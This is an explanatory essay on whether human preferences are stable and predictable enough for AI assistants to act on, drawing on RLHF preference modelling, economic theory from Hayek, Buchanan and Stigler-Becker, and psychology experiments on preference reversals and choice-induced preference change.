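# Are Human Preferences Stable Enough for AI to Act on Them, and Would Tracking Them Require Constant Surveillance?

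## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI systems now make choices for people, such as which flight to book or which message to answer first. To do this, a system must estimate what each person wants, usually from what that person has said or done. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, call these wants *preferences*. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, shown in words or in choices. Researchers disagree about whether preferences stay stable long enough for a system to act on them and, if they do not, how closely the system would have to monitor people to track the changes.

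A hypothetical traveller, Ingrid, took four holidays last year. The first three were city breaks. The last, in October, was a week at a lake, which she chose mainly because it was cheap, and since then she has lost interest in cities. In March she asks her AI assistant to book something for Easter. The assistant finds four bookings in her email, three of them for city breaks, and reserves three nights in Lisbon. The city bookings are genuine, but they no longer reflect her preferences.

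Products of this kind already exist. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes Google's Gemini assistant planning a family's spring break from past trips it found in Gmail and Google Photos. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists the feature's known faults. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user has told it "I don't usually eat steak". Only the first error comes from missing information. In the steakhouse case, the user supplied the update and the system failed to use it, so closer observation of the user would not have helped.

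*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring Ingrid's problem. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. One user, for example, likes Socratic discussion but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. The AI model being tested must then pick, from five replies, the one that suits the user now. All 25 models picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. These accuracy figures are a poor guide to everyday failure rates, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.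 The bias towards the outdated reply is the more useful finding, and it persisted when they loosened that filter.

### Two positions

The objection to preference-serving AI has no canonical statement that one could quote. Different writers supply different parts of it. Put together, it runs:

1. Preferences change, and choosing is one of the causes.
2. A system that acts on a person's old preferences serves that person badly.
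3. Only continuous monitoring, meaning unbroken observation of the person's behaviour, keeps the system up to date.
4. Such monitoring amounts to a panopticon.

If all four hold, an AI system that acts on preferences must either serve people badly or keep them under surveillance. A panopticon is an arrangement in which an observer can watch people at any time and they cannot tell when they are being watched. Jeremy Bentham proposed it as a prison design, and Michel Foucault later used it as a model of how modern institutions discipline people.

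Many people argue that preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that they change with age, with hunger, as a decision approaches, and through choosing itself. After a choice, people often value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, though according to the paper this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Ingrid, torn between two lakes, might well come to favour the one she booked, but booking a city break would be much less likely to change her mind if she firmly disliked cities. Her October week may also have changed her tastes simply by teaching her what a lake holiday is like. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that preferences and behaviour shape each other, and that people often do something first and come to like it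 afterwards.

Li and colleagues explicitly state premise 2, that an assistant fails its user if it keeps serving a preference the user has outgrown. The claim that only continuous monitoring would be enough has weaker support. Venkatachary writes that Google is moving towards products that can draw on certain personal information, with the user's permission, "as a continuous stream of context". This is evidence that a large developer wants such a feed, but not that a good assistant needs one.

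The competing view also has several parts:

1. Most of the preferences that an assistant needs change slowly, and many of the changes have causes that others can foresee.
2. People are more predictable than they think, so a modest amount of information about a person goes a long way.
3. Where that information runs out, the system can ask, at intervals or at the moment of decision, and the person can correct it.
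4. A system can therefore serve people well without watching them continuously.

Someone who holds this view can accept that preferences change but deny that keeping up with them takes constant observation. A result in *HorizonBench* supports this position. When Li and colleagues gave two of the newest models only the relevant conversations instead of the whole history, the models did no better, but adding one sentence that stated the preference change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Ingrid's assistant could have got such a sentence by asking whether she wanted another city break.

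How often an assistant would have to ask depends partly on how often preferences change. To set that rate in their simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. One camp can point out that most events changed little, even among preferences that participants had picked as likely to shift. The other can reply that more than one event in six is a lot for an assistant that serves somebody for years. Two ratings also cannot separate *drift*, a real change in what a person wants, from *noise*, variation in the answers that reflects no such change.

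### How AI systems learn preferences from comparisons

A *stated preference* is one that a person reports, and a *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from the person's choices. Franklin and colleagues point out weaknesses in both. People may not report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. With choices, an observer cannot tell, without further assumptions, whether the person wanted the outcome or made a mistake. Operators of recommender systems have nonetheless largely replaced users' ratings with data on their behaviour, because past behaviour predicts later behaviour better than ratings do.

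Both ideas assume that people already have a preference to report or reveal. Another line of research holds that many preferences are *constructed*, meaning that people form them while choosing or being asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats this as a problem for AI training. Stover (2019) took it to mean that consumers' preferences do not exist in advance for an AI to discover.

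Pairwise comparison is the standard way to turn choices into something a machine can use. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They used the answers to fit a *reward function*, the numerical score that an AI system is built or trained to maximise, so that clips people preferred got higher scores. They then trained the system to maximise that score. People had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it tricks such as a backflip. Chatbot developers use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on pairs of written answers.

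The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores, or utilities, of two options, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Suppose that last summer a city break was worth 3 to Ingrid and a lake holiday 1. The gap is 2, so she would pick the city with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same result because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only differences between scores count.

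In practice, the choices are known and the scores have to be estimated from them. Each observed choice is given a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the current scores. The penalty is 0.13 if Ingrid picks the city and 2.13 if she picks the lake. The computer then adjusts the scores to make the average penalty as low as possible. An occasional odd choice has little effect on the scores, since the formula already gives her a 12% chance of picking the lake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for still more noise by assuming that raters answer at random one time in ten.

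The formula doesn't include dates, so a city break has the same utility whether the comparison took place in January or December. Suppose Ingrid's scores swap in the middle of the year, and the system collects one comparison a month. She picks the city about 88% of the time in the first half and 12% in the second, which averages 50% over the year. The formula gives 50% only when the two scores are equal, so the fitted model represents Ingrid as indifferent to where she goes, even though she had a strong preference in both halves of the year.

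Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, identify this as a general fault of the usual training methods, in which real change looks like noise in the data. They make the reward function depend on time and give each comparison less weight as it ages. If the weight falls by a fifth each month, Ingrid's estimated chance of picking the city drops from 50% to about 28%, which is closer to the true 12%. In their experiments, which simulated drift in existing datasets, the method did better than the undated version when preferences drifted and equally well when they did not. The method needs comparisons made after the change, but the mathematics is the same whether they come from a question or from a hidden camera.

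Ingrid's lake holiday does not make all of her assistant's training out of date. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that people who compare chatbot answers are mostly judging how well an answer meets some standard, such as helpfulness, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. That standard can stay the same while Ingrid's tastes change. The information about Ingrid herself does go out of date, and an assistant like Gemini looks it up in her email and photos when she asks for something. If the assistant treats last year's bookings as what she wants this year, it is making a cruder version of the same assumption that preferences are stable.

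### Stability, predictability and authority

Much of the argument conflates three questions: whether preferences are stable, whether someone else can predict them, and whether an AI should act on them.

A preference can change and still be easy to predict. At noon Ingrid would rather have a sandwich than a walk, and at two o'clock, after lunch, she would rather have the walk. Anyone who knew when she eats could have predicted the reversal. Economists sometimes model such cases with a utility that depends on the person's state, so that a sandwich has one value for Ingrid when she is hungry and another when she is full. In that model, her hunger has changed but her preferences have not. So a change in what she would choose does not show that a system must watch her. It could predict the change at lunch from her mealtimes, and knowing that she had changed jobs or had a child might be nearly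 as informative about which holidays she would prefer.

The reverse also happens. Woodward gives the example of a parent who appears in hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course. An assistant might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent loves a son who plays it. The parent may have been indifferent to golf for years, but more observation of the same sort would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Woodward suggests correcting the mistake by telling the assistant, "I don't like golf".

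Noise can also make a stable preference hard to predict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common extension of the choice formula that multiplies the gap between utilities by a number, β, which represents how consistently the person picks the better option. Ingrid's gap is 2, so she picks her favourite 88% of the time if β is 1 and 55% of the time if β is 0.1. In the second case, even an observer who knew both of her utilities exactly could expect to guess her next choice correctly at most 55% of the time.

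Even with complete information about a person's preferences, there is still a question of which preference has authority. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman named Alice who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant has a record of both requests, and watching Alice more closely would not determine which one it should obey.

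Ingrid's case is easier, since she never tried last year to bind her later choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as the general target for AI, accept a single score in narrow matters such as travel planning, where people can usually say how they weigh cost against comfort. They propose that an assistant that helps with a person's whole life should instead aim to meet the standards people would expect of a good assistant. It would still learn the user's preferences, but it would not act on one just because it was the latest.

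When people's preferences change, an AI can keep serving the ones they had at training time (*static alignment*) or update to the ones they have now (*dynamic alignment*). Carroll and colleagues give close mathematical counterparts. One objective scores every action by the person's initial reward function, and the other by the reward function they have when the action is taken. A static assistant would send Ingrid to Lisbon and refuse to order Alice's fast food, while a dynamic one would book the lake and place the order. Most people would probably want the dynamic assistant for Ingrid but hesitate over Alice. The objection about surveillance applies mainly to dynamic alignment, which needs fresh information and so carries a risk to privacy, but the definition doesn't specify whether that information comes from constant observation or from a question before each booking.

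## Theoretical arguments over whether preferences exist before a choice

Asking Ingrid before each booking helps only if she already has a preference. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether people have preferences before they choose. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has mostly assumed that they do. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) note in *Preference Change* that for most of its history, the field also assumed that preferences stay the same. If people form their preferences when they choose, an assistant could watch Ingrid all winter and still not find a preference that exists before her choice.

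### Hayek and Buchanan on what a planner could know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy. He grants that if one mind had all the relevant information, including everyone's preferences, the rest would be a problem of logic, but he objects that no single mind ever has it. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by Friday. People also pursue ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". He argues that much of this knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision.

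Hayek recommends leaving decisions to the people who have the knowledge and sending them short signals about everything else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. He is impressed by how little each of them needs to know. His argument therefore doesn't support the idea that changing conditions call for more central observation. Asking Ingrid before each booking is closer to what he recommends.

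The argument applies only partly to a personal assistant, which does not have to reconcile the plans of millions of people. Most of Hayek's examples also concern means, such as cargo space and idle machines, rather than wants. In a comment on a 2023 post at Econlib, an economics website, the economist Don Boudreaux similarly argues that the original knowledge problem was about the relative scarcity of inputs and would remain even if planners knew every consumer's preferences. Ingrid has a preference that other people have trouble finding out, and nothing in Hayek's essay implies that she lacks one.

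In a short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, the American economist James Buchanan made the more radical claim that people have no utility functions before they choose. Economists often say that a market produces the result an all-knowing planner would have chosen. Buchanan thought that even defenders of markets conceded too much by saying this, because it assumes that people already have complete utility functions, which a planner could read to work out everyone's purchases without a market. In his view, people face real choices, and an economist can afterwards write down a function that they acted "as if" they were maximising, but the choosing produced that function. Since people do not know what they will choose until they are in the process, he concluded that an omniscient designer could not know either, unless one denies free will.

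On Hayek's account, Ingrid's wish for a lake holiday is a fact that she knows and Google doesn't. On Buchanan's account, there may be no fact in February about what she will want at Easter. More cameras or faster computers could help Google discover a wish she already has, but they can't collect or process information that doesn't exist yet.

The Econlib post supports Buchanan with an everyday example. Its writer had often said that he wanted a PlayStation 5, which was then hard to find. When a retailer finally offered him one, he thought about when he would play it and decided he didn't want it, because he was unwilling to take the time from his children, his reading or his exercise. He argues that nobody could have learned this by asking him earlier, because the information did not exist until he had to choose. He adds that if he had bought the console and never regretted it, his earlier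 statements would have been an accurate prediction of his preference, but still not a report of one.

An assistant needs only an accurate prediction to book the right holiday, even if the preference does not exist yet. Tomorrow's rain does not exist yet either, and forecasters predict it fairly well. Buchanan infers that nobody could know the choice in advance because the chooser does not, and that step depends on his reference to free will. Someone who knew how the PlayStation man spent his week, and how firmly he guarded his evenings, might have guessed the outcome before he did. To rule out even good guesses, Buchanan would have to show that free choices follow no pattern, which he does not argue in the note.

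The other half of Buchanan's case is about what makes a market outcome good, and better prediction would not answer it. He defines the order of a market as whatever comes out of voluntary exchange, so a planner who copied the result exactly would still have left out what Buchanan values. According to the economist Robert Sugden, Hayek valued the price system for making use of scattered knowledge, while Buchanan valued the market as a space in which people are free to make exchanges. Similarly, an assistant that booked the same lake Ingrid would have picked has still made the choice for her. She may be glad of that if she handed the choice over, but annoyed if she did not.

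### Preferences that depend on the question

Buchanan had no experiments behind him. Psychologists had been running relevant ones since the late 1960s, and Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed them in 1995. He concluded that people often construct their preferences on the spot, using whatever the question makes prominent. His main evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which a person picks one option when asked to choose and the other when asked to set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found the effect with students, and then repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. This is a typical pair of bets from the casino, with chips worth 25 cents each:

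| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | gain of 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | gain of 9 chips |

Gamblers first chose which of two bets they would rather play, a safe bet or a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. No single pair of utilities fits both answers from that 87%, because their choice implies that the safe bet has the higher utility and their prices imply that the long shot does.

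Sarah Lichtenstein's interview with one student about his reversal shows how firmly a person can hold two conflicting answers. In all three rounds he chose a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein then took him through what economists call a money pump. He agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and sell the safe bet back for 401. This left him 149 points poorer with neither bet, and she could have repeated the trades indefinitely. He saw the problem at once. But when they tried to resolve the inconsistency, he refused to lower his price for the long shot to 399, which he thought was less than it was worth, or to say he would be happier playing it.

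Random error is a poor explanation of his answers. His price for the long shot varied by 150 points, which does look like noise, but it never came near 400. Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this pattern. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Later experiments that Slovic reviews supported this explanation. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were dinners or cinema passes, which are not already in dollars.

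The economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen possible objections to preference reversals and found that the reversals survived all of them. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This could mean that practice uncovers a preference that was there all along, but it could equally mean that the penalties taught people to construct their preferences more carefully. Slovic's review does not settle which explanation is right, and most people get little practice at choosing a career or a surgical treatment.

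Slovic applies his account to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The account gives no reason to doubt that somebody who has ordered the same coffee for ten years wants it again. Even where it applies, constructed preferences can be highly predictable. An observer who had met Lichtenstein's student once could have predicted which bet he would choose next time and which he would price higher. The observer would still not know which bet to give him, and recording another hundred of his answers would only confirm both patterns.

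The account also challenges the view that an assistant can simply ask people what they prefer. If the wording of a question helps to form the answer, an assistant that asks Ingrid which holiday she prefers might learn something different from one that asks how much she would pay for each. Slovic quotes earlier work in which he and two colleagues argued that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should think of themselves as architects helping to build a value, not archaeologists uncovering one, since the value may not exist beforehand. They recommended breaking a complex decision into its dimensions and having people weigh these openly. For Ingrid, that might mean asking about cost, quiet and travel time before mentioning any destination.

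### Stable tastes behind changing behaviour

The University of Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took nearly the opposite position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. The title is the old Latin advice not to argue about tastes, which they reinterpreted to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

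To reconcile this with changes in what people buy, they distinguish goods from what people get out of them. People buy concert tickets to enjoy music, and they produce that enjoyment from the tickets, their own time and a listening skill that grows with practice. Suppose a beginner needs four hours to get as much enjoyment as a trained listener gets in two, and an hour of her time is worth $20. Training cuts the price of that enjoyment from $80 to $40, so she consumes more of it, as people generally do when a price falls. Her utility function, which ranks music against everything else, has not changed. Similarly, Ingrid may have learned what to do at a lake during her week there, so that each day at one now gives her more of the rest she always wanted.

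Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a change in what people believe a product will do for them. They explain fashion by a constant wish for social distinction, which last year's coat no longer satisfies. Their treatment of habit has a direct bearing on how often an assistant should check. A shopper can look for the best price at every purchase, or look once and keep going back to the same shop while the information goes out of date. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the price she pays creeps up at a rate δ with each purchase after a search, the cheapest policy is to search once every

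r = √(2C / δp)

purchases. With a search that costs $20 of her time, an item at $100 and a rate of 1%, that comes to about every sixth purchase. An assistant keeping up with Ingrid has a similar trade-off. Each check costs her attention or privacy, and each omitted check lets the assistant's picture of her get a little older. Checking all the time would be best only if it cost nothing or if her preferences changed extremely fast.

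Stigler and Becker partly answer the question of whether stable tastes are a finding or a way of describing any finding. They say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that one should choose between it and the usual view by asking which yields more useful results. Near the end they call the hypothesis "trivial", since it amounts to advice to apply standard economics as widely as possible. Skill in enjoying music, for example, cannot be measured directly. If a man listens more each year, they can infer that his skill has grown, and if he stops, that it has decayed or that his time has become more valuable. It is hard to think of a pattern of listening that would refute their thesis.

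One of their predictions is that a tax on a harmfully addictive good, meaning one that gets less rewarding with use, will mostly take money from addicts, whereas a tax on a good that gets more rewarding will mostly reduce its use. But they also suggest using the response to prices to decide which kind of addiction a good involves. An economist who did so could not test the prediction, because it would be true by definition. They also admit they cannot explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which looks very much like a difference in taste. The thesis is best read as a rule that researchers should look for a cause when behaviour changes before they attribute the change to fickleness.

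Theories that compete with the rule can explain the same behaviour. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) argues that models with fixed preferences miss changes that come from experience rather than from learning facts. In its model, each option has many features, only some of which motivate a person at a given time, and her preferences can change when a different set of features begins to motivate her. Ingrid's week at the lake might have made quiet matter to her when it had not before. Stigler and Becker would say instead that she got better at enjoying quiet, but both explanations lead to the same choice of a lake at Easter.

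The choice between the two accounts matters less for an assistant than one might expect. Even if her skills changed and her tastes did not, three nights in Lisbon would still be a mistake, and the assistant would still have needed to know about October. Under the economists' rule, the assistant would look at things such as prices, income, age and experience, which often change slowly or leave records. The PlayStation case fits this reading quite well, because the man's priorities were settled before the offer came, but he hadn't worked out how much free time he had.

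### Choices that change the person who makes them

Some changes are harder to describe as new skills serving old tastes. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a first child. Under standard decision theory, a person assigns each outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that prospective parents cannot do this because they cannot know what loving a child of their own will be like until they have one. Having a child may also change what they care about. A couple who treasured their independence may come to be glad that they lost it, and so judge the decision by a different standard from the one they used to make it.

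Paul accepts that people who have already had children can provide evidence for someone deciding whether to do so. But she thinks that someone who decided on that evidence alone, against or without her own view, would no longer be choosing as herself. Paul suggests that people can instead decide based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, believes that decision theory can handle such choices. A person who does not know how much she would value parenthood can treat that value as one more uncertain quantity and use other people's experience to estimate it. Because her standards may also change, his *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that she score each option by a weighted average of the values her past, present and future selves would give it. Ingrid, counting only her present and future selves, might now give a life without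 children 8 and parenthood 4. If she has a child, she will come to give parenthood 9, and if she does not, she will give her childless life 7. With weight w on her present self, parenthood scores 4w + 9(1 − w) and childlessness scores 8w + 7(1 − w). Parenthood scores higher if w is below one third. With equal weights, childlessness scores 7.5 and parenthood 6.5, so she would remain childless.

Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting these weights, so his method helps organise Ingrid's problem but does not fully solve it. The sum also compares one possible future self's 9 with another's 7. Choices reveal only the differences between one person's scores, so adding 100 to every score the parent gives would change none of that parent's choices, yet it would settle the question in favour of having children. Putting the selves on a common scale therefore requires something other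 than observed behaviour, however much of that behaviour is monitored. Formal work on AI faces the same problem in deciding which version of a user a system should serve.

Life choices could be predictable even if Paul's argument is correct. An assistant could use records of other parents to estimate quite accurately how likely Ingrid is to be glad she had a child. She could accept that forecast and still doubt that it should decide the matter, since her gladness would be partly a result of having the child.

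### The dispute over AI and central planning

The debate about central planning has returned because AI can gather and process far more information than planners could in Hayek's day. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu asks whether AI could make central planning work better than markets, but calls this a superficial critique of Hayek. He doubts that an AI could do all the market's calculations, and even if it could, he would worry more about the power it gave to a central authority. He writes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain while millions starved. Acemoglu thinks the deeper challenge comes from companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose business is centralising information, and he wants regulation to keep it dispersed. The Econlib post describes him as believing that a sufficiently powerful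 computer would solve Hayek's problem, which is nearly the reverse of what he argues in the article.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the fuller case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. They model a firm with a head office and local managers, for example a chain of cafés. When only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, the chain does better if she controls the shop. AI changes this by turning what she knows into data that the head office can own, and by raising the number of shops whose data the head office can handle at once. With N shops, of which the head office can process K, central control is sure to be more efficient if

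λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could achieve on her own. With ten cafés and an α of one half, coordination has to make her effort about eight times as valuable if the head office can process two cafés, but only 1.6 times as valuable if it can process all ten.

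Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could instead favor decentralization. Head offices have know-how too, and AI could give a single café owner the demand forecasts and stock control that used to require a large company. He also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. His point is useful for thinking about personal assistants, since it matters whether the system that learns Ingrid's preferences works for her or for a company that sells holidays.

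The café model treats local tastes as existing facts that people can learn and pass on. It therefore addresses Hayek's argument, at least in part, but not Buchanan's, because K measures how much information a head office can process, and raising it does not create information about choices that nobody has made. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are also more cautious about preferences than about other local knowledge. They say that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly and that predictive models do less well when preferences are highly idiosyncratic, though they expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

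Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that computing power was never the obstacle to central planning. One of its arguments is that much knowledge is tacit. For example, a bank manager may sense that a borrower is in trouble without being able to list the cues. This argument gets weaker as machines improve, and the essay concedes that computers now drive well, although driving was once a standard example of tacit skill. Its other argument, which comes from Buchanan, is that taking part in a market changes what people want, so a planner would have no fixed set of preferences to model. The essay's example is the Sony Walkman. Before the 1979 launch, Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company's co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. The essay argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have led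 to the Walkman, because the product helped create the wish for it.

That is probably right about the surveys, which asked people to judge something they had never used, but it is less convincing about data in general. Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars, and he guessed that they would like something smaller. He forecast from a few observations of how people already behaved a preference that, by the essay's own account, did not yet fully exist.

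## Experiments on whether choosing changes what people want

The objection to preference-serving AI begins with the claim that choosing changes preferences. Psychologists call this effect *choice-induced preference change* and have run experiments on it since 1956, but for most of that time they used a method that can produce the same result even when nobody's preferences have changed.

### Brehm's experiment and its flaw

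The American psychologist Jack Brehm devised the method, known as the free-choice paradigm. It has three steps:

1. A participant rates a set of items, such as household objects.
2. The experimenter picks two items that she rated about equally and asks her to choose one.
3. She rates the whole set again.

Researchers then calculate the *spreading of alternatives*, which is the number of points the chosen item gained plus the number the rejected item lost. Suppose Ingrid rates Lake Garda and Lake Como both 7 out of 10, chooses Garda, and later rates Garda 8 and Como 6. Garda gained one point and Como lost one, so the spreading of alternatives is 2.

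Brehm and dozens of later studies found a positive spread on average. Most psychologists explained it by *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their actions and thoughts conflict. On this theory, Ingrid is uncomfortable because she gave up Como's attractions and accepted Garda's drawbacks, and she eases the discomfort by thinking better of Garda and worse of Como.

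In 2010, Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that stable preferences would also produce a spread. Suppose Ingrid's true liking has always been 8 for Garda and 6 for Como. Ratings are somewhat noisy, and she happens to give both lakes a 7 the first time. The experimenter assumes she likes them equally and asks her to choose one. She will probably pick Garda, because she already liked it more. When she rates the lakes again, the best guess is that she will give them 8 and 6. The spread is now 2, though her liking for either lake never changed.

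The proof assumes only that ratings partly reflect preferences, that choices do too, and that ratings contain some error. Suppose a large group of people all gave options A and B the same first rating. If their preferences are stable, there is no reason to expect either option to get a higher average rating the second time. People who choose A tend to like A more, so their second ratings will favour A, while those of people who choose B will favour B. These differences cancel out across the whole group. But the experimenter subtracts the rejected option's rating from the chosen one's for each person, which makes both differences positive, so the average spread has to be positive too.

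Adding a control group that rated the items twice and never chose did not solve the problem. Researchers usually dropped the choosers who had picked the item they rated lower, about a quarter of the total. They could not drop the equivalent people from the control group because they did not know what those people would have chosen. The remaining choosers therefore liked the higher-rated item more from the start than the control group did.

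Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom that used no second rating. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, A and B, and then between the rejected sticker B and a third one, C. They picked B 37% of the time. Children with completely stable preferences would pick it about a third of the time, because a child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of those three orders. The result therefore doesn't show that rejecting B made the children like it less.

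To measure how much of the spread was an artefact, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, as in Brehm's method, and the other half chose after it. A choice made after both rankings cannot have caused a change between them, so any spread among the late choosers must come from what their choices revealed about their existing preferences. The spread averaged 2.20 places among the early choosers and 1.75 among the late choosers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

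They thought the choice might have mattered too little to the students, who made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for early choosers and 0.94 for late choosers, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The artefact therefore accounted for about four fifths of the apparent effect in the first experiment and about half in the second.

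Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the artefact in a computer simulation. They gave each of 80 items a fixed true value, added random noise to every rating, and made the ten simulated participants more likely to choose the item with the higher true value. Over 10,000 runs, choices between items with equal ratings produced a clear spread, while choices between a liked item and a disliked one produced almost none. Psychologists had long treated this difference between hard and easy choices as support for dissonance theory. The simulation produced the same difference without dissonance, because an easy choice reveals little about the items' true values that the ratings had not already shown.

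### The effect after correction

Choosing may still have an effect, but the proof and the simulation show that researchers have to subtract the artefact before they can measure it. When Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that made this correction, they found an effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

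The largest corrected estimate comes from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence that a tendency to publish only positive results explained the effect. If spreads follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that someone who chose between the first and second ratings will have a larger spread than someone who chose after both about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if choosing did nothing. Choosing therefore seems to have a real effect on average, but the effect is hard to see in any single person.

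Another way to remove the artefact is to use choices that cannot reflect existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6. They then told participants that the names of two destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred, but only strings of symbols appeared. After each press, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated equally, with a star above the one on the side the person had picked. Participants later rated the starred destinations higher than before, by roughly a tenth of a point or less, and their ratings of the others did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change.

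This is weak evidence on its own. Izuma and Murayama calculate that the effect is statistically significant only if one assumes its direction in advance. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* describes a later blind-choice test, with 44 people and pictures of landscapes, that found no significant change. The participants in the holiday study also believed they had expressed a preference, so they may have taken the stars as information about their own tastes, as the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory would suggest. If the contrast with the computer's choices holds up, an assistant might make Ingrid fonder of Lisbon by getting her to press the button, but booking Lisbon on its own would not have that effect.

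Evidence on how long the effect lasts is thinner still. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar experiment in which people could see the destinations they were choosing between. Participants rated the destinations again two and a half to three years later. They still rated the places they had picked in hard choices higher than they had at first, and the increase had not significantly faded. But only 18 of the original 39 participants came back, nine of whom had made their own choices. The other nine were a control group, used to show how much of the change was an artefact. A computer first chose for them, and they made their own choices only at the end of the study. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made three years apart may contain different amounts of noise, which would make the comparison unreliable. They add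 that the paper does not report a significant difference between the two groups' ratings after the delay.

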